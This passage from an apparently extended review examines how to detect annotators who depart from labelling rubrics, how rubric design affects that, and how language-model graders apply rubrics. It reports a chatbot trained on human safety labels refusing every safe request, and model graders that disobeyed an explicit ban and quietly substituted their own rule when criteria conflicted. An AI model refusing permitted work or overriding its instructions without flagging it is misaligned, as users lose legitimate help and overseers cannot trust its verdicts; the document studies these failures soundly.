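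### Having annotators judge their own reasons

The methods described so far find suspicious patterns but do not show which labels an annotator would defend. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses two rounds of annotation designed to separate errors from legitimate variation. Four annotators explained their labels in the first round and judged all the explanations in the second. A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepts their own explanation.

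For one pair, annotators judged whether newspaper inserts can cost as much as $5, given that the price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents". Two annotators said that the text left this open because it gave only the lowest price. Another saw a contradiction and explained that the text said 5 or 6 cents, not $5. When that annotator reviewed the explanation later, they rejected it, although two colleagues accepted it. The label counted as an error because its own annotator had rejected the explanation, but a majority vote among the colleagues would have kept it.

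Annotators stood by 88.6% of their 1,933 explanations. The pairs received 878 distinct labels, of which 129 (about 15%) counted as errors. Removing the rejected labels raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so errors accounted for some, but far from all, of the disagreement.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether other methods could find the same errors. Among the 100 labels that each method ranked as most suspicious, 47% were errors when the ranking used other annotators' judgements of the explanations, and 46% when it used GPT-4. The best method based on how a small model learned the labels during training reached 24%, compared with 15% for guessing. GPT-4 was given the explanations and the small model was not, which may account for much of the gap. GPT-4 is also well behind current models, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

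Having annotators judge their own reasons works well for finding slips and misreadings, but not for finding labels based on their own standards instead of the rubric. An annotator who failed an answer for its cold tone will still think it deserved to fail, so the label would be legitimate variation under VariErr's definition.

To detect annotators who use their own standards, a project with a rubric could ask annotators in the second round whether the rubric allows each explanation, or require every label to cite a clause of the rubric. But the procedure takes a lot of time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which comes to roughly 20 minutes of work per sentence pair.

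### Recording how annotators read

An annotator cannot judge a medical answer's accuracy without reading the dose it gives. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded which parts of a text annotators read by blurring everything except the words under the mouse pointer. Its 300 annotators, recruited online, chose the more helpful of two chatbot answers in 1,000 comparisons, with three judgements for each comparison.

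People often decided before they finished reading. They skipped an average of 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end. If a dangerous instruction comes in the last sentence, some annotators will never see it, whatever the rubric says about safety.

Reading behaviour was also related to agreement. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have moved back and forth between the two answers. Most of the differences were small. Annotators who disagreed took 338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315 for those who agreed, and both groups read almost the same share of the words.

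These results don't show that rereading makes labels more accurate, because de Langis and colleagues compared annotators only with one another. Two people may reread the same warm sentence and agree for the wrong reason. The interface also slows reading, as some participants complained, and people may read more carefully when they know someone is recording them.

Reading records are most useful when a rubric requires annotators to look at something specific. If a whole team labels answers without uncovering the dose, the manager knows that they are not checking it, even if their labels agree perfectly. But the records can't show whether an annotator who read every word followed the rubric or judged by tone.

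Attention can also reflect professional habits. *Assessment of L2 student writing* (2018) reports an eye-tracking study of ten writing teachers assessing one student's text. Teachers of English as a second language read it differently from teachers of composition. Such a small study is weak evidence of how particular professions read, but it suggests that records of how people read might reveal different priorities among people who are all working carefully.

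### Describing what the labels reward

When each item has only one label, a project can still look for patterns in the dataset as a whole. Movva and colleagues' method does this for pairwise preferences without requiring anyone to say in advance which qualities might matter:

1. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's.
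2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that here describes each difference using a few of 32 learned features.
3. Show a language model examples in which a feature is strong and have it describe the feature in words. Then check the description against new examples.
4. Use regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, allowing for length.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, including LMArena, which collects votes from people comparing two models' answers. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and formatting such as headings and lists raised it by 19. In the examples with strong refusals that they examined, voters had overwhelmingly chosen unsafe answers over correct refusals of toxic requests.

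They then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the comparisons where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the changed data. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its performance on other tests did not suffer. The method can therefore identify individual labels to correct as well as a general preference. Developers who want safe refusals would not want a model to learn from those votes, even though the voters were not breaking a rubric.

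An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), uses a language model to write principles that explain a set of preferences. People can then inspect the principles for bias. Movva and colleagues found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences with their method, including the preference against refusals, which *Inverse Constitutional AI* missed. ARGO also produces readable descriptions, but extracts them from a trained reward model.

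When the features were used to predict preferences, their improvement over guessing was about two-thirds that of a full reward model. There is also some evidence that they reflect people's reasons. Of the explanations annotators gave for their choices, 60% matched at least one feature active in that comparison, while 33% matched one of four inactive features.

The descriptions can still mislead. In Community Alignment, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Examples indicated that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked, so the drop does not show that the annotators did not care about the environment. Movva and colleagues recommend treating a description as a reason to look at the data, and note that the features are correlated with people's choices without necessarily causing them.

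Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers because their numerical representations of text were unlikely to capture correctness. If someone applied the method to preferences between medical answers, annotators would probably appear to reward warmth even if they all followed the rubric, because warm answers are usually accurate. The analyst would have to add separate accuracy scores to the regression or examine pairs in which both answers are equally accurate.

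### Departures that every annotator shares

A team made up entirely of tone annotators is the hardest case for methods that compare people with each other. The external methods can find it, provided that someone measures the right qualities:

| Method | What it compares the labels with | Would it expose a team of tone annotators? |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-item gold set | Target labels | Yes, if some items set tone against accuracy |
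| Repeat items and stability matrix | Annotators' earlier labels and colleagues' labels | No |
| Association test | Colleagues' labels | No |
| Regression for each annotator | Independent criterion scores and the rubric's weights | Yes, if it includes accuracy and tone |
| Many-facet Rasch model | Colleagues' scores | No, unless it uses accuracy against expert scores |
| Judging one's own reasons | Annotators' later judgements | No, if they defend their labels |
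| Reading records | What the rubric requires people to read | Only if they skip the evidence |
| Readable descriptions | Features of the items | Yes, if the analyst accounts for accuracy |

An external standard helps only if it does not share the annotators' bias. Combining labels from several language models may be a cheap way to create a standard, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) cautions that combining model graders reduces the biases of individual models, not those they share. Discarding the items on which the models disagree can make matters worse, because sometimes only one model flags a real safety problem. A small set of conflict items whose labels people have worked out from the rubric's text is therefore a safer reference than a large set labelled by a panel of models.

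## Which features of a rubric keep annotators to it?

A project that catches the tone annotator still has to relabel the conflict items. A better rubric might have prevented the errors, but how much it helps depends on why the annotator departed from the original. Clearer wording can correct a misreading, and an extra rule can cover a case the rubric left out. It is harder to change the labels of an annotator who knows the rule and disagrees with it.

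### Detailed guidelines against a bare instruction

Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of written guidelines. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, one using detailed guidelines and the other only a short definition.

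| Question | Written guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Meets the criteria | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Meets the criteria | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea behind Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators. The first two values are low because the labels were so lopsided that chance alone would produce about 67% agreement.

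Asking annotators to apply criteria made no detectable difference when they had only a short definition to work with. The posts they disagreed on also did not differ systematically from those that divided annotators asked for their personal feelings. The annotators with the short definition were probably filling its gaps with their own views. Detailed guidelines cut disagreement from 27.5% to 6.3%. Much of what looks like stubborn personal opinion may therefore be annotators filling gaps in the rubric, which more detail can prevent.

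The experiment measured agreement, not how many labels were correct under the guidelines. Because people were assigned to groups at random, the guidelines almost certainly changed how they judged. People may have learned the policy from the guidelines, or they may have picked up a shortcut, such as looking for slurs. The experiment tested the guidelines as a whole, so it does not show which parts mattered.

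### Which details help

In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) tested seven common pieces of advice about writing instructions, one at a time. All versions of the instructions were for the same job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers had to extract information from a picture and provide shortened web addresses. The control version ignored all seven pieces of advice, and seven other versions each followed only one. Fifteen workers completed each version.

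No version was significantly more accurate than the control. Telling workers which tools to use raised accuracy by 0.30, just short of the 0.32 needed for significance, and giving examples raised it by 0.20. Both versions were significantly more accurate than one that only made sure workers could answer each question independently of the others. Wu and Quinn also report that naming the tools beat explaining the criteria for accepting work by 0.4, which would be significant, but their comparisons with the control imply a gap of at most 0.33, too small to be significant.

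The experiment had so few workers per version that it could detect only very large effects, so it is weak evidence against the other advice. The two versions that did best dealt with the most common mistake, failing to shorten the web addresses, so details may help most when they address an error annotators are making. We can learn little about substitution from the experiment, because the workers presumably had no preference for long web addresses.

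### A rewritten rubric

The rubric in the running example fits on one line: pass accurate answers and fail inaccurate ones, regardless of tone. A fuller version might read:

1. Read the patient's question and the details supplied with it, including the patient's country, age and other medicines.
2. Mark each medical statement in the answer as correct, incorrect or not covered, using the attached reference sheet.
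3. Ignore tone, length, layout and anything the answer leaves out.
4. Follow these examples. "Four grams. Do not exceed it." contains no incorrect statement, although it is curt. "I know this is worrying, but six grams is fine" contains one, although it is kind.
5. If the sheet does not cover a statement, or you think the sheet is wrong, flag the answer and explain why. Do not guess.
6. In a separate box, say whether you would be happy to receive this answer.

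The project now decides whether an answer passes or fails, instead of the annotators. It fails every answer with an incorrect statement, sets aside flagged answers and passes the rest.

The tone annotator's 100 errors are the same whatever the reason for them, but the reason determines which change helps:

| Change | Cause it addresses | Errors it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reference sheet | The annotator can't check the medicine and relies on tone | Up to all 100 |
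| Exclusions and boundary examples | The annotator overlooked or misunderstood "regardless of tone" | Up to all 100 |
| A mark for each statement | Tone affects the annotator's overall judgement | Up to all 100, unless tone also affects the marks |
| Separate box for opinions | The annotator wants to object to cold answers | Possibly some |
| Patient details and flags | The question or rubric leaves the case open | None of the 100, but some guesses on other answers |

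These changes are not aimed at the random slips of careless annotators, and they would not stop an annotator determined to grade on tone from marking a correct dose as incorrect to make a curt answer fail.

### Separate criteria and a rule for combining them

In the weighted-sum model, an annotator who gives one overall verdict also chooses the weights, $v$. If annotators score each feature separately and the project applies the rubric's weights, the annotators' own weights no longer matter. But their opinion of one feature can still affect the score they give another. Suppose an annotator scores accuracy from 0 to 1 and lets warmth determine a share $h$ of the score:

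$$\text{recorded accuracy} = (1-h)\,x_1 + h\,x_2$$

An accurate, cold answer then scores $1-h$, and an inaccurate, warm one scores $h$. With the cut-off at one half, the labels on all 100 conflict items are right if $h$ is below 0.5 and wrong if it is above. Scoring features separately therefore corrects the labels when tone has a mild influence, but not when it dominates.

The influence can be strong, as when Lumley's Rater 3 took a mark off for spelling because a text was too short.

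Narrow, observable criteria should leave annotators less room to apply their own standards. An answer's warmth can more easily influence whether they judge it "accurate" than whether they judge that it gives a maximum of four grams. However, narrow criteria do not guarantee agreement, as the oncology fellows in *PanCanBench* showed.

Splitting a judgement into parts also gives annotators more chances to make mistakes. Suppose an annotator mismarks 3% of statements at random, and an answer fails if any statement is marked incorrect. An accurate answer with five statements then has a 14% chance of failing (1 − 0.97⁵), and one with ten statements has a 26% chance. These random mistakes create a systematic bias against long answers, and a model trained on the labels could learn that long answers tend to fail. Having a second annotator check every statement marked incorrect would remove most of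 this bias.

A rubric with several criteria needs weights or an order of priority. Lumley's raters had neither, and they scored clear but irrelevant texts in different ways. Stating weights supplies the missing rule, but annotators who disagree with the weights may still adjust individual scores to get the total they want. This is harder when the project calculates the total, especially if annotators never see it.

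### Recording clauses instead of labels

Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, take this separation further. In their guideline-centred method, which a journal published in 2026, annotators record which clauses of the guidelines apply to an item and never see the possible labels. The researchers then convert the clauses into labels:

$$x \;\xrightarrow{\;h\;}\; G_x \;\xrightarrow{\;r\;}\; C_x$$

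Here $x$ is the item, $G_x$ is the set of clauses the annotator selects and $C_x$ is the resulting label or labels. The function $h$ is the annotator's judgement, which nobody can inspect directly, and $r$ is a fixed rule that assigns each clause to a label. In ordinary labelling, the annotator goes straight from $x$ to $C_x$ without recording the reason for the label.

In the running example, annotators might choose between clauses such as "states a dose above the official maximum" and "every dose is within the official maximum". If the project later decided that a slightly excessive dose should not fail an answer, changing the rule $r$ would not be enough, because the first clause covers both small and large excesses. If these had separate clauses, the project could change $r$ without relabeling the answers.

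Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on sentences from news articles, which annotators had to classify as subjective or objective. There were 12 clauses, five for subjective sentences and seven for objective ones. Two annotators used the ordinary method and two used the new one. Each pair labelled the same 200 sentences in two batches, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

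| Batch | Ordinary pair, labels | Guideline-centred pair, derived labels | Guideline-centred pair, clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Second 100 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

The new method took about 150 minutes per batch, compared with 60 for the ordinary one, and did not improve agreement on the labels. With only two people in each pair, the small differences in alpha may reflect the people more than the methods.

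The low agreement on clauses is more informative. When the guideline-centred pair chose different clauses, they usually still chose the same label. An ordinary dataset would record these cases as agreement, although the annotators had different reasons. Some of the differences may be harmless, since several clauses can describe one sentence, but others could reveal a clause that people understand differently.

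The ordinary pair said they relied more on their own criteria and less on the guidelines throughout the study. They consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. As Ruggeri and colleagues point out, the annotators may have learned the guidelines well enough to apply them from memory, but the labels alone are not enough to confirm this. This pair also had the higher agreement.

Ruggeri and colleagues argue that hiding the labels ensures "by definition" that annotators follow the guidelines. They contrast this with a 2023 project by Jikeli and colleagues on antisemitic messages, in which annotators recorded both a label and the guideline clause supporting it. Those annotators could choose the label first and then look for a clause to justify it.

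Hiding the label attached to each clause makes it harder for annotators to choose a clause to get the label they want, but some labels are easy to guess. An annotator who judges by tone can guess that a dangerous dose means "fail" and select the dangerous-dose clause for a cold answer, even if its dose is safe. But a reviewer can check the claim that the dose is dangerous, which is an improvement on an unexplained "fail".

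Because $r$ converts each clause separately, a sentence with both subjective and objective features could receive both labels. If a project needs one label per sentence, the method also needs a rule for which clauses take priority.

Ruggeri and colleagues also experimented with several machine learning models and argue that recording which clauses annotators chose allows a finer analysis of a model's errors. If a model chooses the wrong clause, developers can see which part of the policy it failed to apply. This works only if annotators choose clauses reliably, and an alpha of 0.29 to 0.39 leaves considerable doubt that they do.

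### Exclusions and boundary examples

Adding "ignore tone" to a rubric takes little effort and could correct an annotator who assumes that a good medical answer must be kind. It is less likely to remove an influence the annotator does not notice. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues that found racial bias in hate speech labels. Instructions aimed at the bias reduced it but did not eliminate it.

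Exclusions also need to name specific influences, such as tone, because annotators can't tell from a ban on "personal opinion" which of their opinions conflict with the rubric. But designers can exclude only the influences they have thought of, and a long list of exclusions may make the few that matter harder to find.

Examples can make the rule clearer if they separate qualities that usually go together. Suppose a rubric illustrates a pass with a warm, accurate answer and a fail with a cold, inaccurate one. Annotators could infer that either warmth or accuracy decides the label. In the rewritten rubric's two examples, the curt answer passes and the kind one fails, so annotators can rule out warmth.

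Wu and Quinn's results offer some support for using concrete examples, but not specifically for examples at the boundary between labels. Annotators can also draw the wrong lesson from an example. If every example of a failing answer in the rubric gives too high a dose, they may overlook other errors, such as a dangerous combination of medicines. Varying the examples should help, though it makes the rubric longer.

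### Fewer levels

A scale with more levels has more boundaries at which an annotator's own standards can change a label. Suppose answers have rubric scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and an annotator adds half a point for warmth. The added half point changes the labels of 5% of warm answers on a pass/fail scale, which has one boundary, and 20% on a five-level scale, which has four.

Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, found much higher agreement on broad classes than on narrow ones. They had 22 people label webcam images of Mount Fuji by how visible the mountain was. The classes were Perfect, Clear, Cloudy and Obscured, plus Bad for unusable images. One of the researchers had already labelled some of the images as a reference:

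| Comparison with the reference | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Exact class | 49.1% |
| Within one class | 95.4% |
| Good (Perfect or Clear) or Poor (Cloudy or Obscured) | 90.2% |

Part of this improvement is automatic. Two people who choose the same class also choose the same group, so merging classes cannot reduce raw agreement.

The reference labels were also unstable. Three months later, the same researcher relabelled 232 images and changed 54% of the exact labels. Some of these changes probably came from the Bad class, which the reference labels did not include. Only 161 of the images received a visibility class both times. If the other 71 all count as changes, the researcher changed about a third of the exact labels on these 161 images. On the same 161 images, 89% of the Good or Poor labels stayed the same.

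Written definitions did not keep labellers to the researcher's boundary between Cloudy and Obscured. Cloudy meant "substantial cloud overlap", while Obscured meant that clouds mostly or completely hid the mountain. When the reference label was Cloudy, people chose Obscured 59% of the time and Cloudy only 21%. Everyone who had labelled more than 30 reference images showed the same confusion. The disagreement therefore seems systematic rather than random, with labellers sharing a different boundary from the researcher's. Merging the two classes removes the effect of this disagreement on the labels without deciding who was right.

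Kappa makes the comparison fairer by adjusting for chance agreement, which is usually higher with fewer categories. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, had two people judge whether a change inside a language model had corrected its false answers. On a five-level scale, they agreed on 17 of 25 answers, with a kappa of 0.54 (one passage of the paper gives 0.45). When the researchers reduced the labels to corrected or not corrected, the two agreed on 21, with a kappa of 0.68. Higher chance agreement doesn't explain all of the improvement, but the improvement depended on only four answers.

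The five-level scale distinguished partial corrections from answers that had become worse. A project that needs this distinction cannot simply merge the levels. Bible and colleagues suggest instead having people estimate visibility from 0 to 100 with the help of reference points, then converting the estimates into classes. This would let a project move a class boundary without relabelling, though they have not tested whether the estimates would be more consistent.

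Using fewer levels mainly helps with gap-filling and small differences in standards. It doesn't help in the running example, where the tone annotator already has only two labels and still gets every conflict item wrong.

### Context, flags and a place for opinions

Annotators cannot apply a rule about official dose limits without knowing which country the patient is in, so they will either guess or judge something else. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed much more when context was missing. Supplying that context is probably the simplest remedy, although the analysis did not test this.

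A rubric will always leave out some details, so annotators need a way to flag items it does not settle. Otherwise their guesses look the same as confident applications of a rule. A flag separates the two, but only if annotators lose nothing by using it, so those paid by the label should receive the same payment for a justified flag.

Flags also take up the designers' time. In *WingIt*, Manam and Quinn propose methods that help workers deal with unclear instructions with as little help as possible from the person who wrote them, using the workers' intuition about what that person needs. This is reasonable when a project wants annotators to extend its designers' judgement, since the annotators are guessing what the designers want instead of expressing their own preferences. Projects should still record those guesses, because a confident guess about an unwritten rule can be wrong.

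A separate field for opinions lets annotators record objections that the rubric doesn't cover. If "fail" is the only way to object to a cold answer, an annotator who thinks coldness is harmful has a reason to fail the answer even when it is accurate. With two fields, the annotator can mark the answer as accurate and also say that they would not want to receive it.

The wording of each question should make its purpose clear. Coyne suggests that "Which best fits company policy?" directs annotators to the designers' judgement, and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" to other people's views. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, changing the question had little effect without detailed guidelines. Even when both questions are well worded, annotators therefore still need a rubric that explains how to answer the policy question.

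There is little direct evidence that an opinion field reduces substitution, but the field can help reveal it. A faithful annotator who prefers warm answers would give different responses in the two fields on all 100 conflict items, while the tone annotator would give matching responses on all 1,000 answers. Matching responses give the manager a reason to check that person's conflict items, but they do not prove substitution, since some people may value accuracy above everything else.

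### Revision after a pilot

Designers usually can't predict every misunderstanding. *Prototype Tasks* (2017) proposes publishing a few sample tasks, collecting workers' feedback and revising the design before the full launch. In a field experiment, tasks revised this way produced better work than the originals. This supports running a pilot, though it doesn't show which kinds of revision improved the work.

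A pilot can expose labels that annotators misunderstand. Davide and Collovà used the label "no regression" to mean that the model's answer had been correct before the intervention, but annotators sometimes took it to mean that performance had not got worse. The researchers renamed the label "already correct" and wrote three further rules to settle the remaining disagreements.

Feedback is most useful for problems that annotators notice, such as a confusing label. An annotator who unconsciously treats warmth as accuracy can't report it, so the pilot needs conflict items as well as comments.

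Cohen's kappa can rise even when a revision to the guidelines produces more wrong labels. Yan (2023), in *How to Write Data Labeling/Annotation Guidelines*, can therefore mislead designers by advising them that they are on the right track if kappa stays steady or rises as they revise. Suppose the faithful and tone annotators begin with a kappa of 0.80. If a revision persuades the tone annotator to judge accuracy, kappa rises to 1 and all the errors disappear. Kappa also rises to 1 if a revision with badly chosen examples persuades the faithful annotator to judge tone, but the share of wrong labels then doubles from 5% to 10%.

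Testing annotators on new conflict items after each revision would distinguish these outcomes.

### The costs of detail

A rubric can become too long to use. Röttger and colleagues mention 300 pages of content guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021. They also note that annotators need enough time to look up rules and an interface that makes this easy. Annotators who cannot find the relevant rule may fall back on personal judgement, so adding rules can make them less likely to follow the rubric.

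Long instructions can also discourage workers from accepting a task. In Wu and Quinn's experiment, the version that explained the criteria for accepting or rejecting work had 199 words, while the others averaged about 91. The share of workers who accepted the task after viewing it was 45 percentage points lower with this version than with the control. Wu and Quinn think the length was probably responsible. The warnings about rejected work may also have deterred people, since rejection meant losing the payment.

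A project can limit the burden on annotators by showing only the rules that apply to the current item. An annotator judging a question about paracetamol needs the entry for paracetamol, not the whole reference sheet. But if the project selects the rules automatically, it may hide one that the annotator needs. The order of the rules also matters. Ballard found that a category's position affected how much attention novice raters gave it.

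A detailed rubric can also produce reliable labels for the wrong quality. Under the rewritten rubric, an answer passes if all its statements are correct, even if it doesn't warn a patient that their cold remedy also contains paracetamol. Every annotator could follow the rubric and still pass a dangerous answer. Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge that prescribed criteria can exclude other valid ones and that guidelines rarely cover every case.

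The opinion box could help designers find gaps in the rubric. If many annotators mark an answer as correct but say they would not want to receive it, the designers should ask why. The annotators might dislike its tone, which the designers have already decided to ignore, or the answer might lack a warning that the rubric should require. Without the box, some annotators might fail the answer and look unreliable, even though they had noticed a real danger.

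### Training and selecting annotators

Training can explain a long rubric and correct misreadings before they affect the data. Röttger and colleagues describe a shift from untrained crowdworkers to annotators with relevant experience, partly because complex guidelines are hard to apply. Practice is especially useful when annotators get an explanation of the relevant rule after each mistake, not just a score.

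Training is less dependable when annotators disagree with the rule. Even after training, Lumley's Rater 2 applied a stricter standard than her guidelines allowed, and the raters in Eckes's study did not share the same priorities.

Choosing suitable annotators can address causes of deviation that neither the rubric's wording nor a short course will fix. A project that needs people to spot dangerous drug combinations may have to hire pharmacists. How to choose annotators depends on their role. Coyne argues that annotators who supply evidence about facts need relevant knowledge, while those who supply evidence about a community's views can come from a representative sample. Annotators who extend the designers' judgement should be people who are likely to reproduce it.

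InstructGPT's researchers chose annotators partly for their agreement with the researchers' own labels. This can improve consistency even where the rubric has gaps, because the people chosen tend to fill them as the researchers would. But it leaves part of the policy unwritten. If the researchers prefer cautious answers without saying so in the rubric, they will tend to choose cautious annotators, and nobody reading the rubric will know why the labels favour caution.

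Selecting annotators for agreement can also produce a team that shares its employers' blind spots. A US team might choose annotators who, like the researchers, never consider whether a hotline works abroad. Röttger and colleagues recommend employing people with varied backgrounds even when everyone must apply the same policy, because bias can persist despite explicit guidance. A varied team may disagree more at first, but the disagreement can reveal a gap in the rubric that a uniform team would miss.

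Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, warn that designers who believe a strict manual controls every decision may blame annotators when the manual fails, even though it may have left them free to interpret its rules in unexpected ways. The designers might then look for "better" workers when they should revise the task. If the only instruction is to identify "a good output from a chatbot", for example, even the most careful annotator has to guess what the researchers want.

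Before replacing an annotator, a manager should therefore check whether the rubric settles the disputed items, because a new annotator will face the same gap if it doesn't. If the rubric does settle them and the annotator missed the rule, explaining it or adding a clearer example usually costs less than recruiting someone else. An annotator who understands the rule and can apply it, but still fails accurate answers for being cold, may be better suited to a project that collects annotators' opinions.

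## Does giving the rubric to a model instead of a person solve the problem?

A project can give the rubric to a model grader, a language model that applies it in place of a person. A model doesn't tire or lose money by working slowly, so it seems less likely than a person to judge by tone. Model graders agree well with people on narrow criteria, but they fill gaps in a rubric without flagging them, and graders from different companies often make the same mistakes.

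### How a model grader applies a rubric

The grader receives an item, one or more criteria and instructions, and returns a verdict on each criterion, often with a short explanation. By default, *Autorubric* sends each criterion in a separate request, and software applies the weights afterwards. A grader that sees only the spelling criterion has no other marks to balance, so it can't lower one to make up for another, as Lumley's Rater 3 could. The grader can also reply that it cannot assess a criterion, much as an annotator can flag an item.

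Some grading prompts explicitly prohibit graders from using their own standards. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI coding agents in which graders answer yes or no to each criterion. The grading prompt for one group of tasks includes the instruction "Do not make your own quality judgement" and another not to consider whether the behaviour a criterion requires is desirable. When one grader, Claude Opus 4.5, repeated 510 verdicts five times, it gave the same answer every time on 99.2% of them.

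Such a grader has almost no occasion noise. A project that uses it for every item also has no level or pattern noise, because there are no other annotators to differ from. But its labels may still depart from the rubric. If the grader judges by tone, it will mislabel all 100 conflict items in the running example, and there will be no other labels to contradict it.

### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which Mu and colleagues described in 2024, are an early example of rubric grading in training. The company wanted a chatbot that refused unsafe requests politely and answered safe ones. Human labels had caused problems, such as the preference for US hotline numbers, and needed replacing when the policy changed. The new method works as follows:

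1. **Decide what kind of reply each request needs.** A hard refusal gives a brief apology and says that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for example to someone asking about methods of self-harm, also acknowledges the person's feelings. For safe requests, the model should comply.
2. **Write propositions.** These are yes/no statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology or criticises the user.
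3. **Combine them into rules.** Where the policy requires a hard refusal, an apologetic refusal without criticism is ideal, a judgmental refusal is less good, and a reply that complies is unacceptable.
4. **Have a model grade the propositions.** The system uses the probability that the grader answers "yes". If a reply has a 0.90 chance of containing an apology, a 0.95 chance of not being judgmental and a 0.98 chance of not complying, multiplying these gives about 0.84 for "ideal". The system then rescales the figures for all the classes so that they add up to 1.
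5. **Turn the probabilities into a reward.** Each probability $\phi_i$ gets a weight $w_i$, and the weighted sum is added to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on preferences for helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\phi_i$$

6. **Fit the weights.** For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model writes four replies of differing quality, which the rules then rank. Fitting penalises the weights by $\max(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}})$ for each pair. If the better reply leads by only 0.4 points, the penalty is 0.6, and it reaches zero at a lead of one point.
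7. **Train the chatbot** by reinforcement learning to earn a high total reward.

People labelled only 518 replies for this method, and the researchers used those labels to tune the grader's prompts. They compared the resulting chatbot with one trained only for helpfulness and one trained on additional safety labels from experienced annotators. Members of the team then judged the replies without knowing which model had written them:

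| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the other two columns and is high only when both are high. Rule-based rewards gave the best balance, though they allowed some unsafe content that training on human labels prevented.

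The annotators' own standards may not explain why their labels led to so many refusals. The first chatbot trained on those labels refused every safe request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to having too few comparisons that ranked refusals of safe requests low, and had to fix the data. Even if every label is correct, a dataset that covers too few cases can train a model to behave wrongly.

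The method still relied on human standards, because the helpfulness score came from annotators' preferences and the researchers chose the propositions. A proposition about local phone numbers could have prevented the hotline problem, but someone would have had to think of writing it.

Accuracy also depended on which model did the grading. On the 518 labelled replies, the largest grader averaged 93.6% accuracy, the next largest 74.8%, and the smallest 43.8%. The researchers used a grader trained only to be helpful because it was more precise at labelling disallowed content.

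### Rubric grading in 2026

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the company has used these rewards since it launched GPT-4. It also warns that they are harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as judging an essay's quality, and that a biased grader could amplify bias in the model it trains.

Developers have since applied rubrics to subjective tasks anyway. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how rubrics, first used to test models, came to provide training rewards for tasks with no automatic check. In some newer systems, models also write and revise the rubrics.

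Model graders agree well with people when the criteria are narrow. Raghavendra and colleagues compared three models with people on 200 yes/no verdicts and found kappas of 0.78, 0.84 and 0.88. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and a model grader judged whether chatbot replies broke particular rules. The kappa between the grader and the annotators was 0.71, within 0.05 of the kappa among the annotators.

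The choice of grader may hardly matter if the rubric is good. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes converting exams and their official answers into rubrics. Small, cheap graders gave the same scores as expensive ones, and differences between graders accounted for only 0.2% of the variation. Without the rubric, scores rose and the graders began to disagree.

How closely a model's scores agree with people's depends heavily on the type of criterion. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had five models and three people score the same answers in eight Indian languages. When the criterion was whether an answer met checkable requirements, the models' agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with each other. That figure fell to 66% for whether the answer contained invented information and 58% for whether the language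 was acceptable. *BenGER* (2026) reports a similar pattern for German legal answers, with the highest agreement on structured criteria and the lowest on presentation and form.

Good results on narrow criteria are partly due to the people who prepared the criteria. For *SWE Atlas*, three experts reviewed the rubrics, and the researchers dropped any criterion that at least two experts considered invalid, too prescriptive or ambiguous. This removed many gaps that annotators or models would otherwise have had to fill. People might also have followed such a rubric closely, so the high kappas don't show that replacing people with models helped.

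### Filling gaps without saying so

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested what graders do when criteria conflict. They compared pairs of short answers on five yes/no criteria, including correctness, completeness and concision. To rule out reading errors, they gave six openly available models only a list of which answer had won each criterion. An answer could win overall only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on something, the model had to reply that the rubric did not decide. The instructions banned choosing the answer that won more criteria.

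Without step-by-step reasoning, the models made no mistakes when one answer was clearly better or the two were equal. But they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the answers to see which choices were stable. In the 577 cases where the models stuck with the same answer, it was always the one that had won more criteria, so the models had substituted a different rule for the one they were given.

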